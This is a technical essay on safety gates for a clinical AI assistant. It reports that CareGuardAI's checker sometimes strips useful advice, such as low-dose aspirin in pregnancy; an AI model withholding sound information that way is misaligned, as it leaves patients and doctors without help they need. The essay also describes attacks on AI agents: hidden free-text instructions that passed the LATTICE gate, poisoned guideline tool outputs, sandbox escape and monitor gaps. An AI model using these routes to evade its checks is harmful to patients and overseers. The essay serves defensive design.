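The standard format matters because two programs can write the same value differently. If one component writes a dose as 500 and another as 500.0, the hashes differ and the gate rejects a legitimate prescription. Calboreanu had to fix a hash mismatch and a number-format error like this when first connecting the system's parts.

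Calboreanu tested the frozen copy by changing the originals during an evaluation. One test replaced the action's target and tool, another changed the policy, and a third changed the decision tree that accompanied the action. The gate gave the correct verdict each time, and the action test also confirmed that the outside copy had changed. LATTICE passed these and the other tests in a group of 22 on bypassing the gate. It also stopped all 21 attacks in a separate set, only one of which concerned timing. Zero successes in 21 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 13.3 per cent, by the same calculation as for Fokou's legitimate cases.

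Larger tests covered the rest of the evaluator. Four models from different companies each produced 1,000 sequences of proposed actions. LATTICE allowed no unsafe actions, but it also allowed no safe ones without human approval, because the policy required a specific field that the models had filled in as free text. In a separate run that was more informative about normal work, the system executed 6,000 of 10,000 prepared actions on a real computer and withheld the other 4,000. None of the executed actions were unsafe.

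In another set of 176 attacks, LATTICE stopped all 142 that used structured fields such as the target or tool, but none of the 34 that hid instructions in free text. Calboreanu leaves free text to a separate filter. A clinic would need such a filter for messages to patients, since a frozen message can still contain bad advice.

The results come from a system for authorised security testing, and Calboreanu designed both the system and the tests. The results are good evidence that copying a request protects it from later changes, but no test altered an outside record, so they provide no evidence about changes of that kind.

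### Checking the record again

Freezing the request would not stop the amoxicillin, because the prescription never changed. If the gate also froze the allergy list, it would preserve outdated information. The system should freeze the request but read the patient's record again.

The rule for each transaction has to name the facts it depends on. For a prescription, these might be the patient's allergies, current medicines and kidney results. The evaluator logs which version of each it used. Just before sending the prescription, the executor requests a new check, and the evaluator compares the current versions with the logged ones. If the allergy list has changed, the approval no longer counts and the prescription goes back to Dr Osei with the change shown beside it.

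A very small gap remains between this second check and the write. Only the record system can close it, by comparing the versions and saving the change in a single operation. FHIR, the exchange standard that ChatEHR uses, lets a program make an update conditional on the version of the entry it is changing. Checking that version alone would not detect the allergy, because FHIR stores allergies and prescriptions as separate entries.

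Approvals should also expire. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a general system that addresses "lingering authority", where a permission remains valid after its task has ended. PORTICO withdraws each permission as soon as its task closes. A clinic could cancel all unused approvals when the doctor closes the chart, but a queued prescription would need an exception or a new approval.

A timing fault is visible in the logs only if they contain more than the evaluator's verdict. They also need the request's hash at approval and execution, to show whether the request changed, and the record's version at the check and at execution, to show whether the record changed. Regularly searching the logs for long gaps between approval and execution would also show where the risk is greatest, for example in the pharmacy queue.

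### Commands with unseen contents

An evaluator can approve a harmless-looking command that runs a harmful file. Fokou acknowledges this limitation in Parallax, which evaluates a command to run a script without reading the script. If the agent wrote the script, Parallax evaluates the file write and the command as two transactions, but neither evaluation covers what the script does when it runs. Sensitivity labels help if the script contains text copied from a sensitive file, but not if the model has written new code.

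Clinical software has many equivalents of a script, such as saved reports, letter templates and order sets (prepared groups of orders). Suppose the evaluator allows the agent to run a saved report called "Dialysis patients, tomorrow", and someone later edits the report to return every patient in the hospital. The evaluator still allows the agent's request because its name and arguments have not changed.

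In the logs, the name stays the same while the number of returned rows jumps from 40 to 200,000. If the executor also logs a hash of each file it runs, the edit is visible even when the row count hardly changes.

The remedy is to approve a file's contents as well as its name. A person reviews the report, the evaluator stores its hash, and the executor refuses any version with a different hash. The agent must not be able to edit reviewed files, and the executor should not run files that the agent has written. A clinical assistant can usually do without a general command for running scripts, because its developers know which functions it needs.

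Fokou suggests two further measures for future versions of Parallax. One would record where each file came from and send agent-written files to a stricter check, and the other would analyse a script before running it. Analysis is useful but hard to make complete. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects, in which 69.0 to 98.6 per cent of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. This is a good reason for a clinic to permit a few reviewed files instead of trying to recognise every dangerous one.

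### A compromised trusted base

An intruder who controls the executor can bypass the evaluator, because the executor can use its password without requesting a verdict. Fokou recommends ordinary precautions for Parallax's engine, such as signed program files, builds that others can reproduce and few outside connections. These make a compromise less likely but do not limit its effects.

Calboreanu analyses which guarantees would remain if each assumption behind LATTICE failed. If an agent escaped its isolated environment, none would be certain. To limit the damage, the design puts the evaluator on a separate virtual machine, requires more than one person to authorise policy changes, and includes a switch that cuts the network or power independently of the software. None of the published tests simulates such an escape.

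A clinic can reduce the damage further by having the hospital's login system give the executor a short-lived permission for one clinician and one open chart, instead of a password that opens every chart. An intruder who takes over the executor can then open only the charts of patients in current sessions, unless the login system has also failed.

The trusted base's own log may show nothing unusual, because an intruder can stop it from recording or add false entries. The record system's log is better evidence if the executor cannot alter it. A hospital can also replay past decisions on a clean copy of the evaluator. A different verdict suggests that somebody has changed the rules or the program, although replay cannot reveal a transaction that the evaluator never received. If the hospital finds a compromise, it should first cancel the executor's permissions at the record system, because a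 stop command may not work on a compromised program.

The trusted base can also fail without an intruder. During Calboreanu's tests, a policy in the wrong format made the evaluator skip its rules without warning. Calboreanu changed the program to refuse every action in that case. In the logs, this kind of fault would appear as allowed transactions that no rule justified. A hospital should test the evaluator with a deliberately damaged policy file before launch.

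### Outages

Refusing every transaction when a check fails protects the data, but it can harm a patient whose doctor needs the record. For example, an emergency doctor cannot wait an hour to learn an unconscious patient's allergies. The right response depends on which component has failed.

| Response | What clinicians can still do | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Nothing through the assistant | The evaluator or login system is down | A doctor without another route lacks a needed record |
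| Read-only service | View fixed items, such as allergies and medicines | Writing has failed, but the evaluator works | The service may show an old copy of the data |
| Rule-based fallback | Receive fixed alerts and use prepared functions | The model is slow or down, but the evaluator works | The rules miss situations that nobody foresaw |
| Ordinary record system | Everything that their own login permits | Any part of the assistant is down | Work is slower, and the record system may be down too |

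A read-only service still needs the evaluator, because it could open the wrong chart. Some hospitals may want to keep a copy of the data for outages. Such a copy reintroduces the timing fault, so the screen should prominently show when the copy was made. A doctor who reads "no known allergies, as of 06:00" at least has a reason to ask the patient.

Pylarinou and colleagues propose a surgical monitoring system with a rule-based fallback, which replaces an agent if the model takes longer than two seconds, produces an error or requests a tool not on its list. The system logs the change and alerts a clinician. Fixed rules also handle emergencies when the model is working normally. In one of the paper's scenarios, a patient's blood pressure falls during heart surgery. A rule alerts the team within 100 milliseconds, and the model's analysis follows about a second later. These times are design estimates.

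In the proposal, the component that activates the fallback is itself an agent that runs on a language model, so a failed model server could disable both the agents and their replacement. An ordinary program should watch for failures instead. A single forbidden tool request also triggers the fallback, so text in a patient's notes that repeatedly prompts such a request could keep the model out of service. It would be less disruptive to refuse the request and alert a person after several such requests.

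When a second model uses up its daily budget, the result is a partial outage that staff may not notice. Parallax blocks an action if this model crashes or fails to answer. Once the budget is gone, however, Parallax carries on without the model's judgement and may approve an action that it would have blocked after a crash.

The gap is widest for actions that skip the classifier by default, such as sending email. Fokou does not specify what checks them after the budget runs out. If only the handwritten patterns remain, Parallax has the same arrangement that performed badly in run-012.

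The second model's verdicts would stop appearing in the logs while messages continued to go out. The clinic can refuse those messages or send them to a person. It can also give each clinician a separate allowance of checks, so that one busy or misled session cannot use up everyone's, and it should warn staff before an allowance runs out.

For most failures, the safest response is to return to the ordinary record system. Dr Osei logs in with her own account, and the hospital's usual access rules apply. This works only if the ordinary system does not depend on the evaluator and staff practise using it often enough to stay quick. In the US, the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers electronic patient data, supports keeping this route open by requiring organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary data in an emergency.

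If the executor crashes just after sending a prescription, it may restart with no record of the result and send the prescription again. Each transaction therefore needs a unique number so that the receiving system can recognise and reject a duplicate.

### Logs that reveal tampering

Investigators need a log that nobody can quietly rewrite. Both Parallax and LATTICE use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

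hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes and no longer matches the value used in entry 501.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can defeat a plain hash chain by recalculating every hash after the altered entry. LATTICE therefore signs each entry with a secret key stored away from the log. In Calboreanu's tests, the system detected a changed entry, rejected a chain checked against the wrong key, and blocked new entries after the log was closed. By default, the gate blocks all actions if it cannot sign its log, so a logging fault can cause an outage.

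Even a signed chain can lose its newest entries without a visible break. Calboreanu suggests regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere independent, so that only entries made since the last publication can be lost this way. A hospital could send the hash to another department's server every few minutes.

The log should record each approval before execution and the outcome afterwards. If an approval has no recorded outcome, staff need to check that transaction by hand. Signatures cannot reveal a transaction that bypassed the log, so the hospital still has to compare the log with the record system's own log.

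A detailed log is also a new collection of patient data. Pylarinou and colleagues propose storing the model's full reasoning but restricting who can read it. Clinicians would see a summary, quality reviewers could read the whole text, and regulators could request it formally. Technical staff would receive a version with pseudonyms.

### Undoing a transaction

Before changing or deleting a file, Parallax saves a copy, called a snapshot, and links it to the action and the evaluator's decision. By default it keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. If a clinic's assistant changed 300 entries a day, these would cover only a third of a day's changes.

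Snapshots don't have to slow the system much. Rashidi reports that a general system called DeltaBox saves and restores an agent's environment in under 10 milliseconds by storing only what has changed.

Restoring a shared medical record is harder than restoring one user's file. Suppose the assistant wrongly changes Margaret Hale's chart on Tuesday, and a nurse adds her penicillin allergy on Wednesday. Restoring Monday's version of the chart would delete the allergy entry. The executor should check that nobody has since edited the entry it changed, reverse only that entry, and keep both the error and the correction in the record's history.

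Restoring a snapshot cannot undo a sent message. The hospital may be able to delete the message from the patient portal, but Margaret may already have read it and halved her dose. Staff would then have to contact her and confirm what she has taken. A short delay before sending would give Dr Osei time to cancel the message. It would also lengthen the gap between approval and execution, so the system would have to check the record again when the delay ended.

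### Legal duties to keep records

Section 164.312(b) of the HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations to have mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing or using electronic patient data, but it does not prescribe a hash chain or a list of events. Because organisations must examine the activity as well as record it, storing unread logs is not enough. Regularly comparing the evaluator's log with the record system's would therefore serve a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

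Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only books appointments may fall outside both groups, but one that recommends doses is likely to count as a medical device.

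Pylarinou and colleagues say their signed, append-only log complies with Article 12. A signature helps show that nobody has altered an entry, but Article 12 is mainly about whether the system records the right events. Nobody can establish whether their design does this until a working system produces a log.

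## Harm from transactions the evaluator allows

Suppose Dr Osei uses the assistant to renew Margaret Hale's metformin. Every transaction satisfies the rules, so the evaluator allows a draft order for the existing dose. But Margaret's latest eGFR is 27, and doctors at this hospital stop metformin when eGFR is below 30. The rules require the model to request the eGFR result before drafting the order, but they do not make the order depend on that result.

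Authorisation determines whether Dr Osei is allowed to prepare this order for Margaret. Access rules don't contain the medical knowledge to judge whether the order is clinically right for her today, and the answer can change with one blood test. She can therefore come to harm even when the evaluator, executor and filter all work as specified.

### A guideline with the wrong content

The text returned by a guideline lookup influences whatever the model proposes next, even though the lookup seems to be one of the safest transactions. The request names no patient, goes to an approved library and changes nothing.

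In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 models recognise an altered guideline. Every model received the same 500 invented emergency and inpatient cases. Each case included a clinical question and two guideline excerpts, presented as the output of two tools. One excerpt was authentic, and the other contained a single change, such as a missing warning, a different dose or a false sign of authority. The model had to choose the more trustworthy excerpt.

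The models chose the altered excerpt in 4,266 of 10,500 decisions, or 40.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right 78.2 per cent of the time and the worst, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 44 per cent. The order of the excerpts affected accuracy more than the choice of model did. The models were right in 82.3 per cent of decisions when the authentic excerpt came first and 36.7 per cent when the altered one came first.

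In 67.2 per cent of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent. Most of these errors therefore look like missed differences between the excerpts, and an altered text does not have to be persuasive to go undetected.

Omar and colleagues report that models chose the altered excerpt 56 per cent of the time when the change affected safety, for example by removing allergy information. This figure may be too high, because the paper's counts by type of change add up to 12,002 decisions and 5,616 wrong choices, more than the study's totals. The models were most reliable with excerpts marked as outdated, choosing them only 11.9 per cent of the time, but a clinic has the least need for a model here, since ordinary code can check a date.

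The test was simpler than real use. Both excerpts were in the prompt, the models could not search for anything else, and Omar and colleagues did not test any defences. In a clinic, the model would often receive only one version of a guideline and have nothing to compare it with, which could make a missing warning even harder to notice.

If the evaluator lets the model read a source, the system still has to check where the text came from and what it contains. The executor can fetch guidelines only from a library in which every document has a named owner, a review date and a stored hash. The library should return only the current version of each guideline, so the model never has to choose between two. To check the content, a program can list every sentence that has changed since the last reviewed version for a pharmacist to approve, which would make a deleted warning obvious.

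These checks will not catch an error in the authentic guideline if the pharmacist misses it too. They also delay updates, so urgent safety notices need a faster route into the library.

### A correct result that the model misreads

The model can also make mistakes with accurate data. Suppose its search returns three eGFR results for Margaret: 58 in January, 41 in May and 27 in September. The model mistakes the first row for the latest result and tells Dr Osei that her kidneys are working well enough for the current dose. The evaluator correctly allowed the search, and the filter had nothing to remove.

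A dose check in the executor would stop the resulting order. Just before the executor sends an order, ordinary code compares the medicine and dose with the patient's latest kidney result, allergies, weight and other medicines, using limits from a reviewed drug database. The check would catch this order whether the model had misread the kidney result, relied on an altered guideline or repeated last year's prescription. It works only where somebody has written down a limit. If Margaret's kidneys were healthy but another doctor had stopped her metformin last week without recording it, the order would pass.

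Such checks easily become too broad, and clinicians already override many of the drug warnings they receive. A hospital could reserve automatic refusal for a few absolute limits and show the other warnings to the doctor who signs the order.

The developer can also require the model to cite a record entry for each clinical statement. Code then confirms that the entry exists, belongs to the patient in the session and contains the stated value. This would catch an invented result or one from Maureen Hale's chart, but not the misreading above, because 58 is in Margaret's record. To catch that error, the rule must also require the cited entry to be the most recent result, and the screen should show its date.

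A citation is also weak evidence for a conclusion. The model could cite all three results correctly and still wrongly describe Margaret's kidney function as stable. A program can check each number against the record, but a person has to judge whether the numbers support that description.

### Permitted totals that reveal a diagnosis

In the next example, which uses invented figures, each answer is accurate and harmless on its own. The manager of a dialysis unit is allowed to see totals but not patient charts. She uses the assistant for her reports, and the evaluator blocks any total below ten.

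| Permitted question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many patients in the unit have a diagnosis of depression? | 40 |
| How many of the unit's patients with depression joined before 1 September? | 39 |

The manager knows that only one patient, Mr Lowe, has joined since then. The totals differ by one, so Mr Lowe has depression. If both answers had been 40, she would have learned that he has no such diagnosis. She could also learn this unintentionally, from the same figures in two routine reports.

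*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in language model agents, calls this kind of disclosure composition and concludes that controls on single steps address it least. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes the same risk in agents that analyse databases. Hospital records are especially exposed because they cover almost everyone the hospital treats. The UK's Government Analysis Function says that administrative data, unlike surveys, usually include most eligible people, so someone looking for a particular person can assume that person is in the data.

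Minimum group sizes are the usual protection. *A scalable, aggregated genotypic–phenotypic database for human disease variation* describes a health database that returns results only if at least five people match, and groups ages into five-year bands. Two US research networks, PCORnet and ACT, replace small counts with "≤10 patients". But *Balancing Accuracy and Privacy in Federated Queries of Clinical Data Repositories* notes that users of these networks can still combine results to learn about one patient. The networks therefore require participating sites to audit researchers' queries.

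The choice of ten is largely a convention. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* attributes ten's popularity to its being a memorable round number that others use. A higher minimum leaves fewer opportunities for subtraction, but the manager's answers of 40 and 39 would pass any minimum up to 39.

The evaluator could apply the minimum to differences as well, and refuse a total if its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. This would stop the second question about Mr Lowe. It would not stop every combination. Suppose 22 patients with depression have dialysis in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, and Mr Lowe is the only patient who comes at night. Any two of the groups differ by at least ten people, but all three totals together give him away:

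40 − 22 − 17 = 1

A query budget limits how many questions a person may ask. It does little to stop someone from subtracting one answer from another, because two questions can be enough. An allowance of 20 questions a day leaves 190 possible pairs, and two colleagues can also compare answers. Budgets work better against bulk copying. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, describe how repeated questions can gradually extract the contents of a document store. This takes many queries, so session and daily limits slow the copying and make it visible.

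Another option is to add a small random error to each total. *Privacy Protection and Secondary Use of Health Data* warns that the average of many answers to the same question approaches the true count, so the system must identify its users and stop repeated queries. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 patients, averaging 100 independent answers reduces it to 0.3, which is small enough to distinguish 40 from 39.

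Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much all the answers together can reveal about any one person. The limit is a number called ε, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. A common method for counts adds a random error with an average size of 1/ε, and the ε values of separate answers add up. If the unit allows a total ε of 1 for 20 questions, each answer gets 0.05 and the average error is 20 patients. That error would be tolerable in a count of 5,000 but would make a count of 40 useless.

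For a small unit, prepared reports are probably the best solution. *Anonymization*, a review of methods for protecting personal data, explains that people who write their own queries have much more freedom to find a weakness than people who receive totals chosen by the data's owner. Hospital staff could check a fixed set of monthly totals together, and compare them with last month's, before the manager receives them. The manager would no longer be able to ask new questions whenever she liked.

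A language model can also judge whether a new question is dangerous in combination with earlier ones. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, using 119 synthetic scenarios. Several agents each held a table that was harmless on its own. For example, one table linked customer numbers to names, and another linked customer numbers to purchases. An attacking model questioned the agents and tried to combine their answers.

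| Defence | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step about the question | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also considers what the questioner could infer | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Agents share their query histories, and any one can refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing histories gave the best balance, but about three in ten harmless tasks still failed, many of which had also failed with the weakest defence. Patil and colleagues gave the attacking model a correct plan for combining the answers, so the test was harder than most real misuse. The result still suggests that a useful limit across a session requires a record of what everyone has asked, which is itself sensitive.

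### Advice without a tool call

Suppose Dr Osei asks the assistant whether Margaret can stay on her current dose, and it wrongly answers yes. Dr Osei then renews the prescription in the ordinary record system under her own login. The model has made no tool call, so an evaluator that checks only actions has nothing to refuse. Fokou places this outside the scope of Parallax, along with text that persuades a user to do something harmful.

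*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study since extended to models from 2026, measured how dangerous such advice could be. The researchers prepared 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. The researchers then compared the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools with these ratings.

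Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. Omissions are especially hard for an evaluator to catch because a test the model never proposes produces no transaction. Even if the model had full access to the ordering system, every order the evaluator checked could be correct while a necessary one was missing.

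These rates probably overstate the harm in ordinary use. The scoring program often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it, and a doctor would usually add some steps of her own. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems. The clinical tools, which search medical references before answering, had the lowest error rates. Blocking the model's access to guidelines to keep out altered ones could therefore cause more harm than it prevents.

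A developer can bring advice under the evaluator's control by treating each on-screen answer as an outgoing message, which the evaluator receives before the clinician does. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for patients' questions. A small model first classifies the question and requests any missing facts, such as whether the patient is pregnant. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer, and two evaluators score it from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for false statements. The system releases the answer only if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise, it rewrites the answer up to three times and blocks it if the scores are still too high.

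On three sets of test questions, between 98.7 and 99.8 per cent of the final answers met this standard. But the evaluators that decided whether to release the answers also supplied the scores, so the result mostly shows that the answers passed the system's own checks. A separate test of the evaluator that checks for false statements used 200 examples with known answers. Given one true and one false answer, it would rate the false one as riskier about 77 per cent of the time. It was weakest on plausible errors, which are also the errors a clinician is most likely to miss.

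CareGuardAI can also remove useful information when it makes an answer safer. In one example from the paper, a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The unprotected model tells her to consult her doctor and adds that doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. CareGuardAI's final answer refers her to a specialist and omits the information about low-dose aspirin. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too cautious with low-risk questions. Wu and colleagues traced many severe errors to omissions, so tests of a text evaluator should cover what it removes as well as what it lets through.

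CareGuardAI takes an average of 13.8 seconds per question, including writing the answer. It also has no access to patient records, so it could detect that "continue metformin" is medical advice but not that Margaret's eGFR is 27.

A more capable reviewer may help. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's advice and found that results improved only when a strong model made the final revision. Teams of models from different companies also did better than one company's model reviewing its own work. CareGuardAI, by contrast, uses small models as evaluators, chosen so that they can run locally.

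Dr Osei can still reject bad advice, but clinicians also miss errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received sound suggestions from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in half the cases.

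Withholding all advice would also have drawbacks. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote better plans when they could use GPT-5.4 than when they used only conventional resources, but they left out many good recommendations that the model had given them. A review screen should therefore help the doctor notice what is missing from her plan, for example by listing the recommended tests she has not ordered.

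### The evaluator as a store of patient data

The evaluator in the original renewal example needed little more than the user, the patient number, the recipient and the existing prescription, but each additional check requires more information.

| Check | Typical false block | Patient data that the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and interaction limits | A specialist's deliberate use of an unusual dose | Medicines, allergies, weight and test results |
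| Citations to the record | A symptom the patient mentioned today that nobody has recorded yet | Every cited entry, including notes |
| Evaluator for outgoing text | Useful advice that resembles a prescription | The question, the answer and enough of the chart to judge them |
| Limits across a session | A reasonable follow-up question about a similar group | Past questions and the patients each total covered |
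| Clinician review | A correct message that expires while the doctor is busy | The proposal and its evidence, collected on one screen |

An intruder who reached an evaluator running all these checks could find charts, conversations and a history of questions in one place. Aroua and colleagues describe a similar danger in medical chat systems, where a session's stored context can expose a whole telemedicine transcript if someone gains access to it during debugging. A text evaluator that uses a hosted model would also send parts of the chart to another company.

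A second model that checks advice against the full chart also loses its information independence, because the chart includes the referral letter that may have misled the first model.

The hospital can reduce the data the evaluator holds by running some checks inside the record system. The evaluator sends the proposed order and receives only yes or no, so it never holds Margaret's kidney results. The record system must use its own fixed limits, because if the evaluator could choose the limit, an intruder could ask whether her eGFR was above 64, then above 32 or 96, and so on. Seven answers would identify any whole number from 1 to 128.

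Other checks can run as separate programs without credentials and delete the patient data when the transaction ends. The log can store each record entry's identifier and version instead of its contents, but investigators will then need the record system to reconstruct a decision.

A check for combined queries is harder to treat this way because it needs a history of past queries. If the evaluator deletes that history every night, the manager can ask for one total on Monday and the other on Tuesday. But an intruder who gets into a history kept for a year can read a year of questions and the lists of patients behind them. Prepared reports avoid much of this problem because the hospital can check new totals against those it has already released, without recording what each person asked.
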